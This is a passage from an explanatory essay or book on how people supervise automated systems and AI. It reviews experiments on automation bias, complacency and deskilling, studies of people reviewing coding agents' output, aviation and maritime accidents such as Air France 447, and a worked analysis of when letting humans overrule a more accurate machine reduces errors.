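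*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail of an experiment with the same design and 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the system caught 14 in its reliable state and 9 in its unreliable state. People whose system alternated between the two states were soon catching more than 80 per cent of its failures. Detection stayed low in the group whose system was constantly reliable or constantly unreliable, and the researchers were surprised that it made no difference which. When they switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

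The finding suggests that a machine's consistent performance makes people inattentive, perhaps more than high reliability does. But the most reliable system in these experiments still missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so they did not test how people watch a machine that is almost always right. When people had no task besides monitoring, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. Bainbridge's half-hour limit may therefore apply to displays where almost nothing happens, while busier people may miss faults because they are attending to something else.

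People can miss malfunctions even when they judge sensibly where to look. Each malfunction in the 1992 experiment lasted ten seconds at most. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch only about half of them, yet glancing that often might be sensible for a person who also has to steer. To show complacency in the strict sense, an experimenter would have to record how often people looked and work out how often they should have.

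*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that watched the instruments and gave advice. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had a computer aid, which gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on another six. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

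| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 with no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with an automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, even though an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted them, and only one student resisted all six.

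Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better. Whether the aid was worth having depends on how much harm the errors it introduced would do, as in the comparison between the captain who scrapes the harbour wall and the machine that occasionally runs aground. The students estimated that the aid was right about 81 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time. They underestimated it and still relied on it when they should not have, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning that it was fallible.

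These experiments compare people with and without automation, or with steady and variable automation. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments to study the effects of giving the machine more of the work. More automation improved performance while everything worked, but it made people perform worse after a failure and left them less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely when a system chose actions as well as analysing information.

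Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning objected that most such evidence came from simple laboratory tasks. In their own study, licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant did not show the expected trade-off. Such operators have long training, work in crews and understand the plant, which may protect them. The Royal Majesty's officers were also professionals, but they had no formal training on the automated bridge, and their example suggests that experience at sea does not replace that training.

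### When faults are rare

Machines that outperform their supervisors may fail far less often than the systems in these experiments. If a machine makes one faulty decision in 10,000 and a supervisor reviews 100 decisions a day, she will see a fault about once every 100 working days. She has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in any given 100 days. During such a period, a colleague who approved everything unread would have the same perfect record, so their employer could not tell from the results which of them was checking.

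Her mistakes are much more common than the machine's. If she wrongly objects to 1 per cent of its good decisions, she will raise about 100 false objections for every fault she meets. Even if she catches 80 per cent of the faults, only about one in 126 of her objections will be justified. If she speaks up only when she is very sure, she will raise fewer false objections but miss more faults. An officer who approves a machine's list of military targets has the same problem, with far worse consequences.

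*Humans and Automation*, a review of how people misuse and neglect automated systems, observes that designers often ignore how rare a condition is when they decide how sensitive to make its alarm. The alarm then gives so many false warnings that people stop using it.

Checking every decision may also cost more than it is worth. If a day of reviewing costs €300, the employer pays €30,000 for every fault the supervisor meets. If she catches half of them, each fault caught costs €60,000, so reviewing every decision is worthwhile only when a fault does more harm than that. If the machine improves to one fault in 100,000, the cost of each fault caught rises to €600,000. A manager might then reasonably stop reviewing routine decisions and spend the money on those where a fault would be catastrophic. It makes little sense to keep the supervisor at her desk, assume that she catches nearly everything,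 and treat her approval as proof that the decisions are sound.

### People who supervise AI agents

Because of AI agents, people who were not hired as supervisors now do this kind of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the check but broke one of the stated requirements or failed in an unusual case. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent.

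Reviewers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 when they handed in the work. Their confidence was about as high when they had caught the defect, so an employer would learn almost nothing by asking them how sure they were. Time was a better indicator. Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. Those who resolved the defects also spent a larger share of the task without typing. They may have been reading or thinking, but a system that measured clicks would record this as inactivity.

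Participants with more skill in Python, the programming language used, caught more defects, but those who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more. This is reassuring only if experience teaches people when to interrupt, and in this study familiarity with agents did not help people notice a hidden fault.

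A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but a single correct task afterwards may be enough to undo the effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task on which the check had failed, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people, so the result needs repeating.

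The agent also delivered a defect on four of the six tasks, so it was far from almost always right. Reviewers of a better agent would have less reason to check its work. But some of the defects were hard to find. Participants resolved 8 per cent of them on one task and 75 per cent on another. Some of the people who missed a defect had run tests that could not have revealed it, or had misread a result that did, so more effort would not have been enough.

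Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research on reliance over a longer period. People came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate, and those who had come to rely on the direct answers were later worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article summarizes its author's own research and describes an association, but the findings fit the laboratory results.

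### Do the remedies work?

Employers usually respond to a missed fault by telling people to be more careful. Alberdi (2009), who studied computer aids in health care, objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that training or new procedures will fix every such error, when the errors have several causes. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) goes further. It applies Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the standard human factors remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation. The evidence for particular remedies is mixed and depends on whether the person has missed an event or followed bad advice.

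Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless they were accountable for their results.

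Making people accountable worked less well on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Perhaps professional pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Reminding people of their responsibility may also do nothing by itself. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which stressing that users were responsible for the final hiring decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

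The pilots in that experiment were also likely to "remember" seeing instrument readings they had expected but that had not been there. An organisation that relies on people's reports of what they checked may therefore get false answers from honest people. False memory might also explain the chief officer's testimony about the Loran-C receiver, although nobody can now establish that.

**Training and a second person.** Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of events they missed when the aid stayed silent. This makes sense because people can remember to check advice they receive, but silence gives them no cue to check anything. Crews of two did no better than people working alone on either kind of error. A second person helps only if he looks at something different, and the Royal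 Majesty's master looked at the same map as his officers.

Practice with failures might help more than a lecture about bias. The Royal Majesty's second officer spent most of his three weeks of onboard instruction reading manuals, watching others and using the equipment in normal conditions. The NTSB noted in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the US Coast Guard that he probably had very little experience of malfunctions. A simulator could have shown him a lost satellite signal in an afternoon. Bainbridge supports such practice but warns that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular failures.

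An interface can require people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call this and similar devices cognitive forcing functions, and Dissanayake and colleagues write that they encourage people to engage more deliberately with a problem. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that such devices reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations of the advice did, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

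The main drawback of solving every problem before looking at the machine's answer is that it saves no work and adds the task of comparing the two answers. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The method also does not show which answer is right when they differ. It suits a doctor with a few difficult cases better than a supervisor with 100 reviews a day, although the supervisor could use it on a random sample.

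**Planted faults.** Supervisors miss faults partly because faults are rare, so an employer could plant extra ones. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage. If the employer adds one deliberately wrong decision to the 100 a supervisor reviews each day, she will see about 100 planted faults for every real one. After 50 days, a supervisor who has caught 40 of the 50 planted faults has an estimated detection rate of 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points, and her employer can distinguish her from a colleague who approves everything.

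Bainbridge opposed making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. Her objection is weaker if supervisors know that some faults are planted and learn straight afterwards which ones, because they can then discount those faults when judging the machine. The result for variable reliability and the brief alertness after a visible failure both suggest that planted faults would help, but neither experiment tested them. An employer can also plant only the faults it has thought of, and the people who installed the Royal Majesty's equipment had not thought of a receiver that sent plausible positions without a satellite signal. And supervisors who find that almost every fault is a test may treat a real one as a test too.

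Designers can make a machine easier to watch. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously", and participants in the coding study readily found the defects that made a check fail. The NTSB similarly recommended that ships have alarms that continue until someone silences them, and navigation systems that compare positions from independent receivers. If the autopilot had compared the satellite receiver's position with the Loran-C position, it could have sounded an alarm hours before the grounding without anyone having to be vigilant.

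Designers can also reduce the number of misleading answers. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias. Automation bias therefore lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while AI assistance raised it by more than nine overall. The researchers then studied how the AI went wrong and adjusted it to give clinicians fewer chances to be misled.

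An automatic comparison catches errors more reliably when its two sources are independent. A ship's position can come from satellites or from radio stations on land, and a cable fault in one receiver leaves the other unaffected. An independent source is harder to find for an agent's code or a hiring recommendation. If a company uses one AI model to check another, and both learned from similar data, they may make the same mistake and agree, as the Royal Majesty's two dead-reckoning positions did.

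## What happens to a commander's skill when the machine does the work?

A ship's officer who takes over from a failed autopilot must steer, work out where the ship is and understand what the autopilot was doing when it stopped. Watching the autopilot gives her little practice at any of this.

A commander who can't do a task by hand may have lost the skill or never had it. An officer who docked by hand for twenty years before the docking computer arrived may be rusty, and a refresher course might restore her skill. An officer who joined the ship last year never learned to dock by hand, so she has no skill to restore. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. A poor result on a single test doesn't show whether an officer has forgotten how to dock or never learned.

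### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed. At about 2 am the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 2.10, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose.

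The engines were working and the aircraft was close to level flight at 35,000 feet. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up while he fought a roll with almost stop-to-stop movements. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot at the controls applied full thrust and raised the nose again. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. When the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and less than three minutes later it hit the sea, killing everyone aboard.

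The copilots had probably never learned to do what the situation required, although commentators often cite the crash as proof that pilots have forgotten how to fly. The one at the controls had 2,936 flying hours and his colleague had 6,547, but long-haul pilots do almost no hand-flying at cruising height, and BEA found that neither man had trained for it. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger than at cruising height, and they had known the warning was coming.

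They also misunderstood what was happening. The copilot at the controls may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, because he had wrongly learned in training that shaking could be a sign of excessive speed. He may also have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which was true only while the protections were on. The equipment made matters worse, because it displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed, and the guidance bars sometimes directed the copilot to raise the nose. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so when he lowered the nose and the speed readings returned, the warning started again. Other crews had dismissed brief stall warnings in earlier incidents, and BEA expected more to do so. Better handling alone might not have saved the flight, because the pilots also needed to recognise the stall.

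### Which flying skills last

In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position, which suggested that the two kinds of skill fade at different speeds.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave most of the work to computers. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer, turned off. Yet the pilots had kept most of their manual skill. With both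 systems off, they left the assigned course on only one of 48 occasions during the arrival. They missed 15 per cent of their speed assignments, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, a difference small enough to be chance.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the route. All had learned to do this with radio beacons, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but four never set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum safe height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one completed the exercise without a serious error. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without these aids has to build and update a picture of the flight in his head, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

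The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and switched off the system that would have announced them. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Went off course or height, or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
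| All airspeeds wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The last fault resembles the one on Air France 447. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning. But half of the group set off the warning at least four times before they sorted out the problem, and one pilot set it off 13 times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulator session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their reasoning skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they think about something else. But the same correlation would appear if some people concentrate badly both in the simulator and at work. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they had to rely on the pilots' own accounts of their early training to infer that skills had declined.

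### Endoscopists before and after AI

One study compared doctors' performance before and after they began working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648, or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000.

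The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and motivated when the AI was off. If so, they still had the skill but were using it less carefully, and a clinic could probably correct that faster than it could reteach a lost skill.

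The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed. The number rose mainly because Poland's national screening programme was suspended, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients changed too, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The fall was largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, as you would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

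In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients examined with AI, which is also below the 28.4 per cent from before the system arrived. Hurried examinations or a different mix of patients could have lowered both later rates, but so could doctors searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off. The study did not include similar clinics without AI in the same months, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

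Other evidence on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings "a reassuring signal". The Polish result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it does not establish that AI made these doctors worse.

### Learning with the machine

The evidence that people learn less when a machine does the work is stronger, because experimenters can assign the machine at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, those who had been given the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant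 did not make people significantly faster.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of hidden defects, programmers who knew Python better caught more of the agent's mistakes. Someone who learns Python by letting an agent write it may therefore finish the job but be worse at supervising the agent on the next one.

In Shen and Tamkin's AI group, people who asked for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had the assistant write everything. But participants chose how to work, and those who asked for explanations may just have been more interested. The study was also small, with 52 participants, and a quiz after one session is weak evidence of what people would know after a year.

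An earlier and much larger experiment found a similar effect in mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with practice problems. Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48 per cent higher marks in practice, but when they later sat an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. This supports the idea that the harm comes from receiving finished answers, though it isn't a replication of the programming result.

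### Why Go players got better

Professional players of the board game Go improved after machines overtook them. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues later used a program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

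This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the colonoscopy study, because every professional went through the change at the same time. The researchers also used a program to grade players who had been learning from similar programs, so a player could raise his score by memorising openings it rated highly. Memorised openings do win games, however, and such a large change at that moment probably had something to do with the programs.

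Go players use programs very differently from how airline pilots use autopilots. A Go player chooses his moves unaided in a real game, then compares them with the program's choices to see where they differ and how much his own moves reduced his chance of winning. He soon has to play unaided again, against an opponent who has prepared the same way. An autopilot flies the aircraft before the pilot has decided anything. It doesn't show him what would have happened if he had flown the aircraft himself, and he may never need to fly it himself.

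Pilots can copy some of the Go player's method. Casner and colleagues describe a standard procedure in which the computer calculates where to begin the descent and the crew checks the result with a rough calculation of their own. A ship's officer could likewise write down the course she would choose before she looks at the program's. Doing this for even five decisions a day would be useful practice.

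### Manual practice and simulators

Regular manual work is the obvious way to keep a skill, and Casner and colleagues recommend more of it, without either the autopilot or the flight director. But this practice costs money when the machine does the job better. Suppose a ship docks 200 times a year, and each docking by hand does €500 more damage on average than one by computer. If the captain docks by hand once a month, her practice costs €6,000 a year. Suppose also that the computer fails once in 500 dockings, that a failure causes a €100,000 accident unless she prevents it, and that practice raises her chance of preventing it from 70 to 90 per cent. The practice then saves €8,000 a year (0.4 × 0.2 × €100,000), which is more than it costs. If the computer improves until it fails once in 5,000 dockings, the saving drops to €800. Unless a failure could cost far more than €100,000, the owner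 would then have good reason to stop the practice, even though the captain would be less prepared for the next failure.

People can practise in a simulator without causing damage, but they may learn only how to do the exercise. Both copilots of Air France 447 had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous six months. They knew what was coming, and in the exercise they saw conflicting speeds without the many alarms they met over the Atlantic. Neither called for the procedure on the night of the accident. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, too, pilots whose airlines gave them practice with puzzling instruments handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. BEA recommended regular hand-flying exercises at high altitude, more realistic simulators and training that takes crews by surprise. Pilots are hard to surprise in a simulator because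 they expect something to go wrong, but an instructor can at least vary the fault and not announce it.

Professional bodies are starting to set standards for skill with AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers how doctors acquire and maintain the competence to use these tools. A doctor who is competent with AI can still perform poorly without it, so a clinic that wants to measure her unaided skill has to switch the AI off and count what she finds.

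### Can a commander practise judgement?

Docking by hand maintains a captain's skill at docking, but it does much less for her judgement about whether to sail before a storm, when to overrule an officer, or how much risk to take to be on time. At the end of "The Ultimate Computer", the M-5 has shut down and Wesley's ships are about to fire. Kirk keeps his shields down, gambling that Wesley, whom he knows, will not destroy a ship that has stopped fighting. He is right, but steering the Enterprise for an hour a week could not have prepared him for that decision.

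The captain of Air France 447 also had to make decisions unrelated to handling the aircraft. He went to rest without clearly naming the copilot who would stand in for him or leaving instructions for the weather ahead. He returned after the emergency had begun, and his two frightened colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. BEA found that the rules required no teamwork training for two copilots left in charge, and that airlines had no objective way to compare how well crews worked together.

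Exercises can help with part of this. An instructor can give a captain a confusing report and three minutes to decide what to ask, then review her choices with her. But she will learn less from the review than a Go player does, because no program can score her options in a way everyone accepts. If she stays in port and the storm turns away, she may still have been right. Real decisions of this kind are also rare, and their results may take weeks to appear.

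Most officers learn judgement by making small decisions for years before they make large ones. A junior officer on a ship, for example, decides when to slow down in mist, and the master corrects her when she gets it slightly wrong. If the company gives those decisions to a program because the program makes them better, she may reach command having made few of them. The company could reserve some decisions for her in open water and good weather, where a mistake would waste only an hour or some fuel, and have the master review them with her afterwards. Its ships would run slightly worse every year as a result, and it might not know for ten years whether she had become a good captain.

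## Does it help to let a human overrule a better machine?

A supervisor who can overrule a machine will correct some of its errors and spoil some of its good decisions. If the machine is nearly always right, she has few errors to correct and many good decisions to spoil, so letting her overrule anything she likes tends to make the results worse. An override helps when she knows something the machine doesn't, or when a missed error would do far more harm than a needless override. There are also moral reasons to let her overrule the machine that don't depend on the number of errors.

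### Counting errors

Suppose a machine gets a share m of its decisions right. A supervisor corrects a share h of its errors and replaces a share f of its right decisions with wrong ones. The machine alone would be wrong in 1 − m of all cases. With the supervisor, the share of wrong decisions is

(1 − m)(1 − h) + fm

which adds the errors she misses to the errors she creates. This is lower than 1 − m only if

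h(1 − m) > fm

If a ship's navigation program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 98 per cent of them right, it makes 20 errors. An officer who catches half of those errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 980 good decisions would correct 10 errors and add about 20, leaving about 30. If the program were right 99.8 per cent of the time and the officer performed the same, she would correct one of its two errors and add about 20.

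| Machine's accuracy | Errors without override | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors with override | Highest f at which overriding helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 19.6 | 29.6 | 1 in 98 |
| 99.8% | 2 | 1 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 1 in 998 |

The better program would make 2 errors by itself and 21 if she could overrule it. Her override would reduce errors only if she wrongly overruled fewer than one in 998 of its good decisions. The share of its errors that she catches (h) will probably also fall as the program improves, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails.

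Put more simply, overriding reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. About 34 per cent of the officer's overrides are right in the first case, and about 5 per cent in the second. A company could therefore test this by reviewing a sample of past overrides, without estimating m, h or f. The reviewers would still need to work out what would have happened without each override, which is often hard.

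An override counts towards h only if the human's replacement is right. In Shaw and Nave's timed puzzles, many people who rejected a chatbot's wrong answer failed to find the right one. An override shouldn't count towards f if it does no harm, as when an officer swaps one safe course for another.

Shaw and Nave's results also roughly indicate h and f for real people. With rewards and feedback, people rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.8 per cent of its right ones. Even if every rejected wrong answer had been replaced with a correct one, overruling at those rates would reduce errors only if the chatbot were right less than about 84 per cent of the time. For people without rewards or feedback, the limit would be about 62 per cent. The puzzles were designed to tempt people into mistakes, so an expert in her own field might do much better. But she would have to do very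 much better to improve on a machine that is right 99.8 per cent of the time.

An override that adds errors overall can still reduce them if it is limited to the situations where the program errs most. Suppose 900 of the first program's 1,000 decisions are on the open sea, where it makes one error, and 100 are in the harbour, where it makes 19. If the officer may overrule it anywhere, the total is about 30 errors, as before. If the company lets her overrule it only in the harbour, she corrects nine or ten errors there and creates fewer than two, so the total falls to about 12. Her judgment is no better, but she can no longer interfere on the open sea, where there is almost nothing to correct.

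### When one mistake is far worse than another

Errors also differ in what they cost. If a machine error that the supervisor could have corrected costs C, and a needless override costs K, overriding pays when

h(1 − m)C > fmK

With the 98 per cent program, letting a human overrule the machine helps only if a machine error does at least about twice as much harm as a needless override. With the 99.8 per cent program, the error has to do about 20 times as much harm. That ratio is hard to reach when the choice is between two similar routes, but easy to reach when the machine's mistake could sink the ship.

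Suppose a shipping company lets its captains abort computer-controlled approaches to a harbour. A needless abort costs €2,000 in fuel and delay, and a grounding costs €10 million. The computer would run a ship aground once in 100,000 approaches. The captains would stop half of those groundings, but they would also abort 2 per cent of the good approaches. Over 200,000 approaches, they would prevent one grounding and make about 4,000 needless aborts, which would cost €8 million. The company would still be €2 million better off, even though the captains would be wrong about 4,000 times for each time they were right.

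The result depends heavily on two of these assumptions. If the captains catch fewer than 40 per cent of the groundings, the aborts cost more than they save. A captain who will probably never see a grounding in her career may well catch fewer than that. The example also assumes that aborting is safe. If one abort in 10,000 leads to a €10 million collision with a ship behind, each abort costs €3,000 on average instead of €2,000, and the 4,000 aborts cost €12 million.

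If stopping is safe, letting a human stop the machine is easier to justify than letting them replace its decision with their own. A docking computer can usually stop and try again, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its pilot has to replace one manoeuvre with another.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

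The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments tested something close to an override.

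Two results show the difference. Researchers had people detect fake hotel reviews and identify birds in pictures, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To lower the AI's accuracy by four points on the hotel reviews, people must have changed at least 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. To raise it by 17 points on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. If so, a commander who needs the machine because she is worse at the task would also be worse at correcting it. This is a hypothesis, which the experiments they pooled didn't test directly.

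The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used simpler AI than today's chatbots. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In the smaller number of tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but the gain could have been due to chance.

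In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed their 2024 review with an analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that combinations are getting worse. The estimate of the loss also rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20.

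AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, and because peer review is slow, many of the experiments presumably used models weaker than current ones. Stronger models would raise m and leave people with fewer errors to correct, but these averages don't show by how much.

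The two analyses disagree about whether it helps for the AI to explain its answers. The 2024 review found no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people who got explanations gained more over working alone, but not measurably more over whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In that analysis, combinations also did better by both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion. The researchers who divided the work may also have chosen tasks that suited it, and Vaccaro and colleagues say controlled experiments are needed to find out whether the division itself helps.

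### What a weaker partner can add

A person who is worse than the machine on average can still be right in some cases where it is wrong, but overriding it is justified only if she knows which cases those are.

Suppose a program is right 98 per cent of the time, a ship's officer is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each decision is a choice between two options, they will disagree on 116 decisions out of 1,000. The officer will be right in 18 of these and the program in 98. If she always gets her way, she will make 100 errors, as many as she would make without the program.

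The 116 decisions on which the officer and the program disagree include 18 of the program's 20 errors, so someone could check those decisions again, with a second radar or a call to the master. If that check is right 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, about six errors will remain among the disputed decisions, plus two that the officer and the program both got wrong, for a total of about eight instead of 20. An officer who is five times as likely as the program to make a mistake can still prevent more than half of its errors, as long as her objection leads to a check and doesn't settle the matter.

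The benefit of letting a person overrule a better machine depends on the person making different mistakes from the machine. A person who reads the same faulty position from the same receiver, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did, will agree with the machine when it is wrong. The benefit also depends on the person working out each decision independently, which takes time.

She can also reduce errors if she has information that the program lacks. Suppose the harbour master radios her that a buoy has moved, but the program still uses the old chart. If she overrules the program only when she has news of this kind, she might do so seven times in 1,000 decisions and be right six times. Her h would be only 0.3, but her f would be about 0.1 per cent, and the number of errors would fall from 20 to 15. It would also help to enter the buoy's new position in the program, if it accepts corrections,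 since she may be off duty on the next voyage.

A commander who can override a machine should be able to say what information she has that the machine lacks. A bad feeling about the ship's course may reflect something real that she can't yet put into words, so it is a good reason to check the radar again. But if there is no time to check and the program is right 99.8 per cent of the time, the feeling is a weak reason to turn the ship.

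### The Überlingen collision

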